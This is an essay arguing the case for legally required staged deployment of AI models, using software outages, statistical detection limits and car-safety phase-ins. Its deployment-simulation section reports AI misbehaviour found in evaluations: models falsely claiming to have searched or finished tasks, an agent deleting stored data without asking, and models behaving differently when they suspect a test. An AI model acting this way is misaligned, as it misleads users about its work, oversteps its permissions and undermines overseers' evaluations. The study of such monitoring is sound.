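# Legally Mandated Staged Deployment as a Way to Catch AI Failures Early

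## What staged deployment is and the case for requiring it

Staged deployment means releasing a product to a limited group first and widening access only after checking how it behaves there. Software companies release routine updates this way, and AI companies have done the same with some of their models. Whether the law should require it for the most capable AI systems is a newer question. The basic argument for requiring it is that testing before release misses some failures, and a small release can expose them while few people are at risk.

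### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike is an American security company whose program runs on business computers and watches for attacks. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent its customers' Windows machines a new configuration file that made them crash. The company withdrew the file 78 minutes later, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the update affected 8.5 million devices. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services.

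The fault was a small mismatch between the file format, which specified 21 input values, and the part of the program that reads these files, which received only 20. This did no harm as long as the 21st field held a wildcard, an entry that accepts anything, because the program then never looked up the value. CrowdStrike's tests used a wildcard there, as did four earlier sets of instructions that began running on customers' machines in March and April without trouble. The July file required a comparison against the missing value, so the program read past the end of its data and crashed Windows. An automatic checker had passed the file because it was also written to expect 21 inputs.

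CrowdStrike already staged the releases of its main program. New versions went to its own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Configuration files skipped all this because their purpose was to respond quickly to new attacks. After the outage the company extended staging to them. In the procedure that CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes, a new file goes first to a small "canary" group of machines and then to successively wider "rings". At each ring the company collects data for a set period and then either promotes the file or rolls it back.

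Four terms describe this procedure for cars, drugs and AI models alike. A stage is a period during which the number or kind of users, places or uses is limited; each CrowdStrike ring is one. A gate is the decision at the end of a stage, based on stated evidence, to widen, hold or withdraw the release. Exposure is how much use the product has had, measured in users, conversations, miles or doses as appropriate. Rollback means withdrawing a release or returning users to the previous version.

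The case also shows two limits of these tools. First, exposure reveals a fault only if it includes the conditions that trigger it. Four earlier sets of instructions ran across CrowdStrike's customers for months without revealing the fault, because none of them used the 21st field. A first ring on 19 July would very probably have caught it, since machines crashed at the next relevant message from the operating system. Second, rollback stopped the spread, but machines that had already crashed needed separate repair. CrowdStrike withdrew the file in little over an hour, yet it reported about 99% of its Windows installations back online only on 29 July.

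### Staged rollout in ordinary software

Staged rollout is routine at large software companies. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) observes that a few features will reach users with bugs however carefully engineers test them, and it lists release to all users at once among the improper methods. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (2026) describes why testing before release is not enough. Meta first tries changes on a system that receives a copy of real traffic. This finds obvious defects with few resources, but engineers struggle to reproduce the scale, hardware and load of the live service. The company therefore monitors the updated machines for a fixed "bake time" after release, and it pauses or reverses the rollout if a check fails.

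Cloudflare's network carries traffic for many websites, and its *Code Orange* (2025) clearly describes a gate for new software. The software handles employees' traffic first, then that of a growing percentage of customers, beginning with those on free plans. Each team must write down in advance which measurements count as success or failure, how the rollout will proceed and what happens if a step fails. This matters because a team that sets its criteria after seeing the results can usually find a reason to continue.

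Yet Cloudflare had the same gap as CrowdStrike. Its configuration changes reached most of its servers within seconds, with no gate. One such change disrupted its network for about two hours and ten minutes on 18 November 2025, and another cut off 28% of the applications behind it for about 25 minutes on 5 December. Cloudflare reported in May 2026 that it now stages these changes as well, and that the November fault would today affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system detected it. This is the company's own forecast, but it is plausible given how quickly the fault appeared.

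Both companies staged their releases of program code but exempted the updates whose whole value lay in arriving quickly. A real reason for such exemptions is that attackers can study a security fix to find the weakness it closes, then attack customers who have not yet received it. CISA, FBI and ACSC's *Safe Software Deployment* (2024), joint guidance from American and Australian agencies, makes this point and leaves the pace of urgent fixes to each manufacturer's judgement. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2024) introduced the guidance by referring to the CrowdStrike outage. The guidance recommends internal use, a canary release, a gradual rollout and an emergency stop, but it is not binding.

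Microsoft went further than the agencies by making staging compulsory for its suppliers. About a year after the outage, it announced in *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) that security companies in its partner programme must release updates gradually, in rings, with monitoring. CrowdStrike says it meets the new standards. Microsoft, a private firm, used its control over the platform to impose these requirements without waiting for a statute.

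This experience with software may not fully transfer to AI. Software gates mostly check simple signals such as crashes and error rates. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that research on canary releases focuses on system and engagement metrics like these, and that little formal work extends it to machine-learning models whose input data keep changing. With such models, conditions can shift while engineers are comparing the new version with the old one.

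### What counts as staged deployment

For AI models, the usual proposal is to stage access through an API, which lets customers use a model while it stays on the developer's servers. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, define the measure as starting with few applications and users and expanding access as monitoring builds confidence in the model's safety. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, note that a developer can roll back a hosted model by updating or shutting down every copy, but loses control once anyone can download its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Both papers therefore put a period of API access before any publication of weights.

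Several familiar regulatory arrangements resemble staged deployment but lack the cap or the gate. A phase-in requires a rising share of products to meet a new standard, as with safety equipment in cars, but the share rises on a fixed schedule regardless of how the products perform. Conditional approval, such as accelerated approval of drugs, lets a company sell a product on early evidence on condition that it provides confirming evidence later. The later review resembles a gate, but there is usually no cap on how many people use the product in the meantime. Post-market surveillance means collecting and analysing reports of harm once a product is on sale. It does not limit access, but every stage of a staged deployment needs something like it to supply the evidence for its gate.

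A regulatory sandbox is closer to staged deployment. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a small, time-limited trial of an innovative product in the real market, under relaxed rules and with safeguards. The trial may look exactly like a first stage, but a sandbox lifts requirements from firms that apply to enter it, while a staging mandate would add a requirement for firms that could otherwise release as they pleased. Tiered access permanently limits who may use a system, for instance to vetted laboratories, and the system would not open to everyone else whatever those laboratories found.

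Two borderline cases put more pressure on the definition.

Suppose a developer gives a model to a few hundred users for thirty days, then releases it to the public on the thirty-first regardless of what those users found. This arrangement has a cap and exposure, so failures can come to light, and the developer may fix some of them in time. But it has no gate, so under the definition used here it is a delay with observation rather than staged deployment. It would qualify if the fixed date were only a default and someone had both the power and the duty to postpone the release on stated evidence. A law that specified only the length of a preview could therefore delay every release by a month without ever stopping a bad one.

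The other case is a release only to trusted partners, organisations that a developer chooses to receive a model before the public does. If access never widens, this is tiered access. If it widens depending on what the partners report, it meets the definition of staged deployment, but it may still be a poor way to find certain failures. Trustworthy, expert users are good at spotting technical errors in their own field, but they will not try to commit fraud with the model and are unlikely to use it like a lonely teenager who talks to it every night. Cloudflare instead chooses free customers for its early stages. They put the new code to ordinary use, and a failure there does less damage. Choosing partners for their trustworthiness keeps harm low during the stage but teaches the developer less about the public release, so it has to decide how much risk to accept in order to learn more.

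### The argument for a mandate

Experts have favoured staged deployment in principle for some years. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, asked 51 specialists from AI companies, universities and civil society what leading AI developers should do. 92% agreed with staged deployment, but only 49% agreed strongly. By comparison, 92% strongly agreed with risk assessment before deployment. Respondents from AI companies supported staged deployment about as much as the others did.

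A year later, Uuk and colleagues asked 76 experts about 27 measures, and staged deployment was not among the resulting eight priorities. Experts who liked it mentioned early detection, unforeseen risks and time to adapt safeguards. Others said that some risks appear only at larger scale or with more varied users, that malicious users could wait for the full release, and that a stage without incidents might give false assurance. Respondents had to rate each measure as if the law compelled developers to adopt it, developers carried it out properly, and a capable authority supervised them. The survey therefore provides evidence about how well staging might work under good conditions, but hardly any about whether a legislature could create those conditions or whether developers need a legal requirement to stage their releases.

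The argument for a legal requirement is easier to examine as six separate premises:

1. Some failures escape testing. CrowdStrike's fault passed several layers of it. The relevant evidence for AI is a record of harms that appeared after release, set against what the developers had tested for.

2. Enough of these failures appear within a limited stage. A fault that affects one conversation in a thousand should turn up quickly, while one that needs millions of users acting at once may never do so. What bears on this is how often known failures occurred, compared with the size and length of stages that developers or regulators have actually used.

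3. Someone notices the failure and reports it. Nobody overlooks a computer that will not start, but a patient may never learn that a chatbot's medical advice was wrong. Studies that search actively for harms, and then count how many had reached a reporting system, would measure the gap.

4. The finding changes the next stage. Somebody has to hold the release, repair the product, narrow its use or withdraw it, often against commercial pressure to continue. The evidence here is the history of gates: how often the people in charge received bad news, and what they did with it.

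5. The harm avoided exceeds the cost of delay. Delay keeps a useful product from people who would have benefited, and it falls on harmless releases as well as faulty ones. Testing this premise takes estimates of the damage that stages prevented and of the benefits that users went without.

6. Developers would not stage enough without a law. Gipiškis and colleagues describe one reason to expect this: if a single developer releases an equally capable model without restrictions, malicious users can turn to that one, and the caution of its competitors achieves little. The way developers released models when no law bound them, especially with a rival close behind, is the natural evidence.

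The first five premises combine by multiplication, which makes the argument more demanding than it looks. Let *e* be the share of releases that carry a serious failure past testing. Of those failures, let *s* be the share that appear during the stage, *r* the share of these that someone reports, and *a* the share of reports that lead to effective action. If *H* is the average harm avoided when the whole chain works and *C* is the average cost of delaying a release, staging pays when

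*e* × *s* × *r* × *a* × *H* > *C*.

In an invented example, one release in ten carries a serious failure, and each of the three later steps succeeds seven times in ten. Staging then prevents harm in about 3.4% of releases. For staging to be worthwhile, the harm avoided in each of those must be at least 29 times the loss from delaying a single release. If each step succeeds nine times in ten, the required ratio falls to about 14. Better reporting can thus strengthen the case for staging as much as a larger stage can, and it may well be cheaper.

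The sixth premise concerns whether a law is needed. A law changes the outcome only for releases that developers would not have staged as well on their own. For other releases, it adds paperwork and perhaps some rigidity. So if developers already stage their releases properly, a mandate could be a poor law even though staged deployment is an excellent practice. But if they skip it under competitive pressure, their general agreement that it is a good idea is no substitute for a requirement.

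## How large and how long a stage must be to reveal a failure

The second premise in the argument for a mandate is that a limited stage will reveal enough of the failures that testing misses. Whether it does depends mostly on how often a failure occurs and how much exposure the stage provides. Simple probability gives a minimum size for the stage, and most complications raise it.

### The chance of seeing a rare failure

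Suppose a failure harms each user with probability *p*, independently of what happens to anyone else. One user escapes it with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* users in a stage escape it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one case occurs is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The table applies this formula to a failure that harms one user in 10,000. The last column gives the figures if only 5% of cases reach the developer, which has the same effect as making the failure twenty times rarer.

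| Users in the stage | Chance of at least one case | Chance of at least one report, if 5% of cases reach the developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 4.9% |
| 30,000 | 95% | 14% |
| 600,000 | over 99.9% | 95% |

If a failure harms one in 10,000 users, a stage of 10,000 users has a 37% chance of containing no case at all. A 95% chance of at least one case requires 30,000 users, and if only 5% of cases are reported, a 95% chance of at least one report requires 600,000. The 5% is only an illustration, but drug-safety reviewers make similar corrections for under-reporting. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* recommends repeating the analysis with the observed cases multiplied by up to ten. An AI developer can also run automated checks on the conversations instead of waiting for reports, although this works only for failures that are visible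 in the text.

A single report may also look like an accident or a user's mistake. If the developer needs three cases to recognise a pattern, the stage needs about 63,000 users for a 95% chance of producing them, even if users report every case.

The formula also shows what a developer can conclude from a stage with no failures. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate, *p*, that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no failures in *n* uses. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Under this "rule of three", a developer who sees no failures in *n* uses can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons as a reminder that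 zero complications in a finite series of patients does not mean zero risk.

If no one is harmed in a stage of 30,000 users, the rate of harm is thus probably below about 1 in 10,000. At that rate, a product released to 100 million people would still harm 10,000 of them. If the developer hears of only 5% of cases, the absence of reports from 30,000 users rules out only rates above 1 in 500. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024), a review of how to interpret drug-safety data, notes that the rule also applies to subgroups. If 300 of the 30,000 users are teenagers and none of them is harmed, the stage shows only that the rate among teenagers is probably below 1 in 100.

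A stage can be large enough to reveal a rare failure and still small enough to limit the harm. If a failure harms one user in 10,000, a stage of 30,000 users will harm about three people on average and will probably reveal the problem. Releasing the same product to 100 million people at once could harm thousands before anyone withdrew it. For driverless cars, exposure is measured in miles, and the numbers are much larger because serious crashes are so rare.

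### When the failure already happens at some rate

Many failures are increases in problems that already occur. Chatbots give some harmful answers now, for example, and the developer wants to know whether a new model gives more of them. One harmful answer is not enough to show an increase, because the developer has to show that the count is higher than chance would explain.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied that family of models, provides a realistic example. Before release, OpenAI forecast that its flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, would produce disallowed sexual content in 0.07% of conversation turns, compared with 0.05% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. A turn here means one reply by the model. Suppose a live stage assigns some conversations to the old model and some to the new one, and the developer wants an 80% chance of confirming the rise with a two-sided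 test at the 5% level. The standard formula for the number of replies needed from each model is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

where 1.96 comes from the 5% test and 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. With *p*₁ = 0.0005 and *p*₂ = 0.0007, this becomes

*n* = 7.85 × 0.0011993 / 0.00000004 ≈ 235,000.

In 235,000 replies, the old model would produce about 118 violations and the new one about 165. Chance alone makes the difference between two such counts vary with a standard deviation of about 17, so the developer needs roughly this many replies to clearly distinguish a rise of 47 from chance.

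If the same extra 0.02% were a new kind of event, 15,000 replies would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Confirming the rise over a background rate takes about thirty times as many replies in total, with a lower chance of success. The gap widens for smaller effects because halving the rate of a new kind of event doubles the sample needed to see it, while halving a small rise over a background rate nearly quadruples the sample needed to confirm it.

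A developer with long records could treat the old model's rate as known and collect data only from the new one, which would cut the number of replies needed to about 109,000. But this assumes that nothing else has changed. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour across several of OpenAI's releases and found that rates often varied more during one model's time in service than between that model and the next. Some of this variation probably came from OpenAI's adjustments to the service. A developer that compares this month's users of the new model with last month's users of the old one may therefore mistake a change over time for a difference between the models. Running both models at the same time, on randomly assigned users, avoids this problem.

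Drug researchers use comparison groups for a related reason. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a safety study that the manufacturer of an inhaled painkiller had to carry out after the drug was approved. By the rule of three, finding no liver problems in 1,250 patients would have put the rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 liver problems in this population even without the drug, so they added a comparison group of similar size from the same period. They also planned on another 10,000 patients from a different period to give the study enough statistical power.

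Monitoring many kinds of failure at once also creates false alarms. OpenAI flagged the rise in sexual content using a test at the 10% level, without correcting for the number of categories it examined. If a developer tests ten unrelated categories this way and none has changed, it has a 65% chance of flagging at least one. Hammad and colleagues describe the same problem in drug trials, where analysts compare many possible side effects and usually make no correction because they prefer a false alarm to a missed harm. Uncorrected tests are reasonable for deciding what to investigate, but they are a weak basis for blocking a release. In the GPT-5.6 example, correcting for 20 categories by dividing the 5% among them would raise the requirement from 235,000 to about 448,000 replies from each model.

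### Checking the data as they arrive

If a new model is plainly worse after two days, nobody should have to wait until day thirty to hold the release. But a developer that checks the results repeatedly and stops at the first significant one will raise too many false alarms, because each check is another chance for random variation to look like a real difference. With ten evenly spaced checks, an ordinary 5% test flags a harmless product about 19% of the time.

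Sequential testing solves this by setting a stricter threshold that allows for all the looks together. Vaccine monitoring provides a well-developed example, the maximised sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT. Statisticians developed it for settings in which new health records arrive every week. At each look, the analyst compares the number of cases so far, *c*, with the number *μ* that the background rate would have produced in the same amount of exposure. If *c* is larger than *μ*, the analyst calculates

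*μ* − *c* + *c* × ln(*c*/*μ*).

This log-likelihood ratio measures how much better the data fit the best-fitting higher rate than the background rate. The analyst chooses the threshold before monitoring begins, so that if the vaccine is harmless, the ratio has only a 5% chance of crossing it at any point in the planned period.

Suppose monitoring will continue until the background rate would have produced ten cases. The threshold is then about 3.5. At the point when the analyst would expect two cases, six cases give a value of 2.6 and monitoring continues, while seven give 3.8 and raise an alarm. A single ordinary test at that point would raise an alarm at six cases, but this method requires a seventh because it lets the analyst look at any time.

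In the chatbot example, a background rate of 0.05% would produce two violations in 4,000 replies, so seven by then would be enough to hold the release. A model several times worse than its predecessor would fail within days on a busy service. Detecting the predicted rise from 0.05% to 0.07% would still take a very long run of data, however the looks are scheduled, because the difference is so small.

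MaxSPRT also depends on a correct background rate. If a news event doubles the number of people asking about a subject, the test may raise an alarm even though the model hasn't got worse. A stage that ends without an alarm shows only that the data did not cross the threshold, which may be weak evidence that the model is safe if the stage had little exposure.

### Delayed harms, clusters and unusual early users

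The calculations so far treat all exposure as interchangeable, but it often isn't. Drug researchers commonly count person-years, so 3,000 people followed for a year provide the same exposure as 36,000 people followed for a month. The two groups are equivalent for a harm that strikes at random from the first day, but the second provides no evidence about a harm that takes six months to develop. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* therefore advises people who read that a trial found no harm to ask how many patients it followed, for how long, and how thoroughly the researchers looked.

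Gradual enrolment makes delayed harms even harder to catch. If users join evenly throughout a thirty-day stage and a harm takes twenty days to appear, only the third who joined in the first ten days can show it before the stage ends. Dependence on a chatbot that builds up over months would be hard to detect in such a stage, however many people took part. The stage has to last longer than the delay, or the developer has to keep following its early users after access widens.

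Even long follow-up of a modest group leaves wide uncertainty about rare harms. Hammad and colleagues give the example of a drug that 6,000 patients take for six months without a case of liver failure. For those 3,000 person-years, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1 case per 1,000 person-years. If the normal rate is 1 per 100,000 person-years, the result is consistent with the drug raising the risk almost a hundredfold.

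Failures also tend to cluster, so each additional use provides less information. Suppose 1,000 early users each hold 30 conversations with a new model, and a failure affects one conversation in 10,000. If the failure occurs at random, the developer has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. But if it affects every conversation of one user in 10,000, because of that person's language or medical condition, then 30 conversations per user reveal no more than one would, and the chance falls to 9.5%.

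Most real cases lie in between. When a developer compares two rates, it can correct for clustering by multiplying the required sample by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of replies per user and *ρ* is the correlation between replies to the same user. With 30 replies per user and a correlation of 0.01, the 235,000 replies in the earlier example become about 303,000. Failures can also cluster in time, as the CrowdStrike crashes did, and an average failure rate doesn't show that pattern.

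The choice of early users can matter more than their number. A failure might, for example, harm 1 in 1,000 people in some vulnerable group and nobody else. If the group makes up 10% of the public, the overall rate is 1 in 10,000, and a representative stage of 30,000 users has a 95% chance of including at least one case. If only 1% of the early users belong to the group, the chance drops to 26%. If the developer excludes the group, for instance by inviting only professional partners, the stage cannot reveal the failure, however many users it has.

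Drug studies have the same difficulty with volunteers, who, as Hammad and colleagues point out, may be more health-conscious than other patients or have more advanced disease. Random selection from the eventual users would remove most of the bias. A developer could also recruit specifically from groups it is worried about. In the example above, 3,000 users from the vulnerable group would give the same 95% chance as 30,000 representative ones. Because this kind of recruitment would seek out the people most likely to be hurt, it would need close supervision and probably their informed consent.

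### Simulating a release with past conversations

AI developers can get some of this exposure without showing users the new model's replies. In deployment simulation, a developer takes real conversations with its current model, removes a reply and has the new model write a replacement. The developer can collect 235,000 replacements if it can pay for the computing, and both models can answer the same messages.

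Williams and colleagues picked user messages at random from ChatGPT conversations, kept each conversation up to that message, and generated the next reply with the model awaiting release. An automated audit then searched the replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. Another model graded the replies for 20 known kinds, from harassment to false claims of having finished a task, and the researchers used the share of replies in each category to forecast its rate after release. They later applied the same graders to real conversations with the released model to check the forecasts. Their data came from about 1.3 million conversations between August 2025 and March 2026.

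OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that these forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. The GPT-5.6 system card reports a lower median factor of 1.2, but on an easier test. OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5, which was already public, on GPT-5.5's own conversations and compared the result with its actual behavior. This tests how faithfully the simulation reproduces the live service, but doesn't account for any change in what people ask once they have a new model. OpenAI could not check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much since making them.

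The forecasts were most useful when behaviour changed a lot. Among disallowed-content categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as under GPT-5.2. Some individual errors were also large. For "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something, the researchers forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2.

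Williams and colleagues report that the simulation got the direction of change wrong for sexual content in all three releases they examined. It first predicted a rise that turned out to be a fall, then twice predicted a fall that turned out to be a rise. The rise OpenAI later forecast for GPT-5.6 was in this same category. Improvements to the simulation since then may have fixed the problem, but until someone checks the forecast against real traffic, it is little more than a reason to watch that category closely during a live stage.

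The evidence that audits can also find new kinds of failure is thin but encouraging. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers showed afterwards that their audit would have found it before release, but this is a single success with a fairly common behaviour. Williams and colleagues assumed that an audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations would recognise a new kind of misbehaviour only after ten appearances, so it could rule out new kinds more common than about 1 in 35,000. The rule of three, which needs only one recognised case, would have given 1 in 233,000. A live stage that relies on a similar audit would also need ten cases. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 uses, a 95% chance of ten cases takes about 157,000 uses, while the same chance of one case takes 30,000.

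OpenAI says that simulation in general is practical only for behaviours that occur at least once in 200,000 messages. A failure at that rate would occur 5,000 times a day on a service that handled a billion messages daily.

The method is harder to apply to agents, models that carry out tasks by running programs and changing files. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the developer wants to predict, so OpenAI uses a second model to imitate the responses of the agent's tools. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of 54,218 past programming tasks from OpenAI's own staff. An automated monitor flagged 34 of GPT-6 Astra's attempts for severe misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. By the formula above, about 30,000 tasks per model would have been enough to confirm an effect as large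 as this halving.

But in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, Astra's written reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test. The rate was 0.76% in the original work, which several models had carried out. A model may behave better when it suspects a test. When OpenAI set aside the tasks in which either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags, so stated suspicion does not explain the difference, though unstated suspicion is harder to rule out. This concern is newer for simulation than for conventional tests. In the earlier ChatGPT study, a detector classified simulated conversations as tests about as rarely as real ones.

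Deployment simulation also gives a rough measure of how much unrepresentative users distort the results. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts using WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 with people who shared their chats in return for free access to ChatGPT. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. Forecasts from WildChat still identified the better of two models about 64% of the time, which is useful to outside auditors who have no access to company data, but a regulator could hardly base a decision on them alone.

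For common failures that are visible in a single reply, simulation can probably replace much of the counting otherwise done in a first live stage. A developer could require a clean simulation before admitting any users, then design the live stage to test what old conversations lack. People ask different things of a more capable model, and attackers change their methods once they can try them on it. The ChatGPT study also left out business customers, users who had opted out of sharing their data, and conversations with attached files. Even a perfect simulation could show only what the model would say, such as dangerous medical advice. Finding out whether a patient acted on that advice requires real users and someone to follow up with them.

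## Phase-in rules for motor vehicle standards

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) phases in many American car safety standards. NHTSA's *Removing Obsolete Directives From Phase-In Reporting Requirements* (2026) describes phase-ins as percentages of each manufacturer's vehicles that must comply in successive model years. These rising percentages resemble deployment stages, and although their purpose was not to catch failures early, the slow spread of new equipment still exposed some serious dangers.

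### How a phase-in works

Electronic stability control uses a computer to brake individual wheels when a car starts to skid. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems; Controls and Displays* (2007) phased it into new light vehicles from September 2008. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) similarly phases in a longer recording time for the devices that store a car's speed and braking around the time of a crash. From September 2028, a rising share of vehicles with these recorders must keep 20 seconds of pre-crash data instead of five.

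| Year of the phase-in | Stability control, from September 2008 | Longer crash recordings, from September 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 55% | 25% |
| Second | 75% | 50% |
| Third | 95% | 75% |
| Fourth onwards | 100% | 100% |

Each manufacturer has to meet these percentages separately. Under the stability-control rule, a company that exceeded its quota earned credits towards later years. If 70,000 of the 100,000 vehicles it built in the first year complied, it earned 15,000 credits and could meet the next year's 75% requirement with only 60,000 compliant vehicles out of 100,000. A company could not use credits to postpone the final deadline of September 2011.

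Manufacturers report their progress under Part 585 of title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations. For the new recorders, a company must tell NHTSA within 60 days of the end of each production year how many of its vehicles meet the requirement and how many do not. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), the stability-control reports were meant to help the agency determine whether a manufacturer had complied. The reports count vehicles produced, so they show how widely a device has been installed but not how well it works.

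A phase-in also sets a minimum share of vehicles that must comply, but no maximum. A manufacturer could put stability control in every car from the first day, and earned credits for doing so. A phase-in therefore lacks the limit on exposure that defines a stage. American law does impose such a limit on driverless vehicles exempted from safety standards.

### What the schedules were for

NHTSA expected stability control to save thousands of lives a year, so it wanted the fastest schedule manufacturers could meet. It first proposed phase-in steps of 30%, 60% and 90%, then raised the figures after studying product plans from six manufacturers. About 29% of model-year 2006 vehicles already had the system. The agency called the final schedule the most aggressive it considered reasonable given the cost and engineering involved. It postponed the rules for dashboard warning symbols until the end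 of the phase-in because many existing systems lacked the standard symbols and would otherwise have earned no credits.

By contrast, NHTSA phased in the recorder rule to give manufacturers more time. An earlier version would have applied to all vehicles with recorders from September 2027, but manufacturers said they needed more memory and backup power. NHTSA delayed the start by a year and added the phase-in, which it estimated would save the industry $36 million to $90 million by avoiding redesigns in the middle of a model's life. It also worried that some companies would disable their recorders rather than comply. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, objected that the changes needed little new hardware and that the delay would postpone safety benefits. The dispute was about how quickly companies could comply, and nobody proposed starting with a small number of vehicles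 to find out whether the longer recordings worked.

Neither schedule makes the next percentage depend on how earlier vehicles perform. If a device turned out to be dangerous, NHTSA could amend the standard or seek a recall, but it would have to begin a separate process while the quota kept rising, as happened with air bags.

### The air bag deaths of the 1990s

General Motors put air bags in as many as 10,000 vehicles of model years 1974 to 1976, then stopped, citing a lack of consumer interest, according to NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations*. Even this small fleet had two deaths that resembled the later ones. One was an unbelted driver who was too close to the bag when it inflated, and the other was an unbelted child who slid forward into the inflating bag as the car braked.

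A much larger trial nearly followed. In early 1977 the Department of Transportation, NHTSA's parent agency, decided to test automatic restraints in the field and negotiated contracts with manufacturers to sell 500,000 cars that it expected to have air bags. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (2000) reports that the department abandoned the trial a few months later and decided instead to require automatic restraints in all passenger cars. The trial would have come close to staged deployment, because the number of cars was fixed and the decision on a mandate was still open.

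A phase-in of 500,000 cars might still have missed the danger to children. At the height of the problem, in 1996–97, passenger air bags killed about 0.8 children per million vehicle-years (one vehicle-year is one vehicle on the road for a year). At that rate, 500,000 cars would have had a 33% chance of causing a child's death in the first year, and it would have taken seven and a half years for the chance to reach 95%. The real chance was probably higher, because far fewer people wore seat belts at the time of the phase-in than in 1996–97. At the same rate, the General Motors fleet had less than a 10% chance of causing a child's death even over ten years, so its one child death was either bad luck or a sign that those early bags were especially dangerous.

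The 1977 mandate never took effect. NHTSA rescinded it in 1981, the Supreme Court found the agency's reasons inadequate in 1983, and the Department of Transportation issued a new rule in 1984. The new rule required automatic protection in 10% of each manufacturer's cars for model year 1987, 25% for 1988, 40% for 1989 and 100% for 1990. Companies could use air bags or automatic seat belts, as long as the car protected a dummy the size of an average man in a 30 mph crash into a barrier. Manufacturers had warned about people sitting too close to an air bag, and the department listed possible remedies, including sensors that detect a small occupant and inflators with two levels of force. It required none of them, and most did not reach new cars until the late 1990s.

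An air bag has to inflate before the person hits the dashboard, and its force is greatest at the start. A rear-facing infant seat in the front of the car puts a baby's head right next to the bag. Unbelted older children slid towards the bag when the driver braked. Most of the fatal crashes happened at low speeds, where the child would probably have survived without an air bag. Short drivers who sat close to the steering wheel were also at risk.

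Driver air bags spread first, partly because a car with one did not need automatic protection for the front passenger until September 1993. Years of experience with driver bags therefore revealed little about the danger that passenger bags posed to children. Passenger bags then spread very quickly. The table shows deaths that investigators attributed to air bags, taken from NHTSA's *Counts of Frontal Air Bag Related Fatalities and Seriously Injured Persons* (2009). The vehicle totals are sums of its registration figures for each model year, and the last column is a rough estimate that assumes 200 million cars and light trucks on American roads.

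| Year | Children killed | Adults killed | Vehicles with passenger bags (millions) | Approximate share of all vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–92 | 0 | 8 | 0.6 | under 1% |
| 1993 | 1 | 4 | 2.0 | 1% |
| 1994 | 5 | 8 | 7.9 | 4% |
| 1995 | 8 | 6 | 17.9 | 9% |
| 1996 | 25 | 9 | 28.1 | 14% |
| 1997 | 31 | 21 | 41.8 | 21% |
| 1998 | 32 | 16 | 56.3 | 28% |
| 1999 | 21 | 3 | 72.4 | 36% |

Deaths fell to 20 in 2000 and to one in 2008. The total from 1990 to 2008 was 296, of whom 191 were children.

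The share of the fleet that had passenger bags when the danger was recognised depends on what counts as recognition. NHTSA confirmed the first death of a child from a passenger bag in 1993, when about 1% of vehicles had them. By then the bags had seen roughly two million vehicle-years of use, about enough to expect one or two such deaths at the later rate. In November 1995, when the share was about 9%, the agency asked for ideas on changing the bags. It announced a comprehensive plan a year later, when the share was about 14%, and changed the crash test in March 1997, when it was about 17%. Driver bags were more common, and by the end of model year 1996 more than 56 million vehicles had them, or over a quarter of the fleet.

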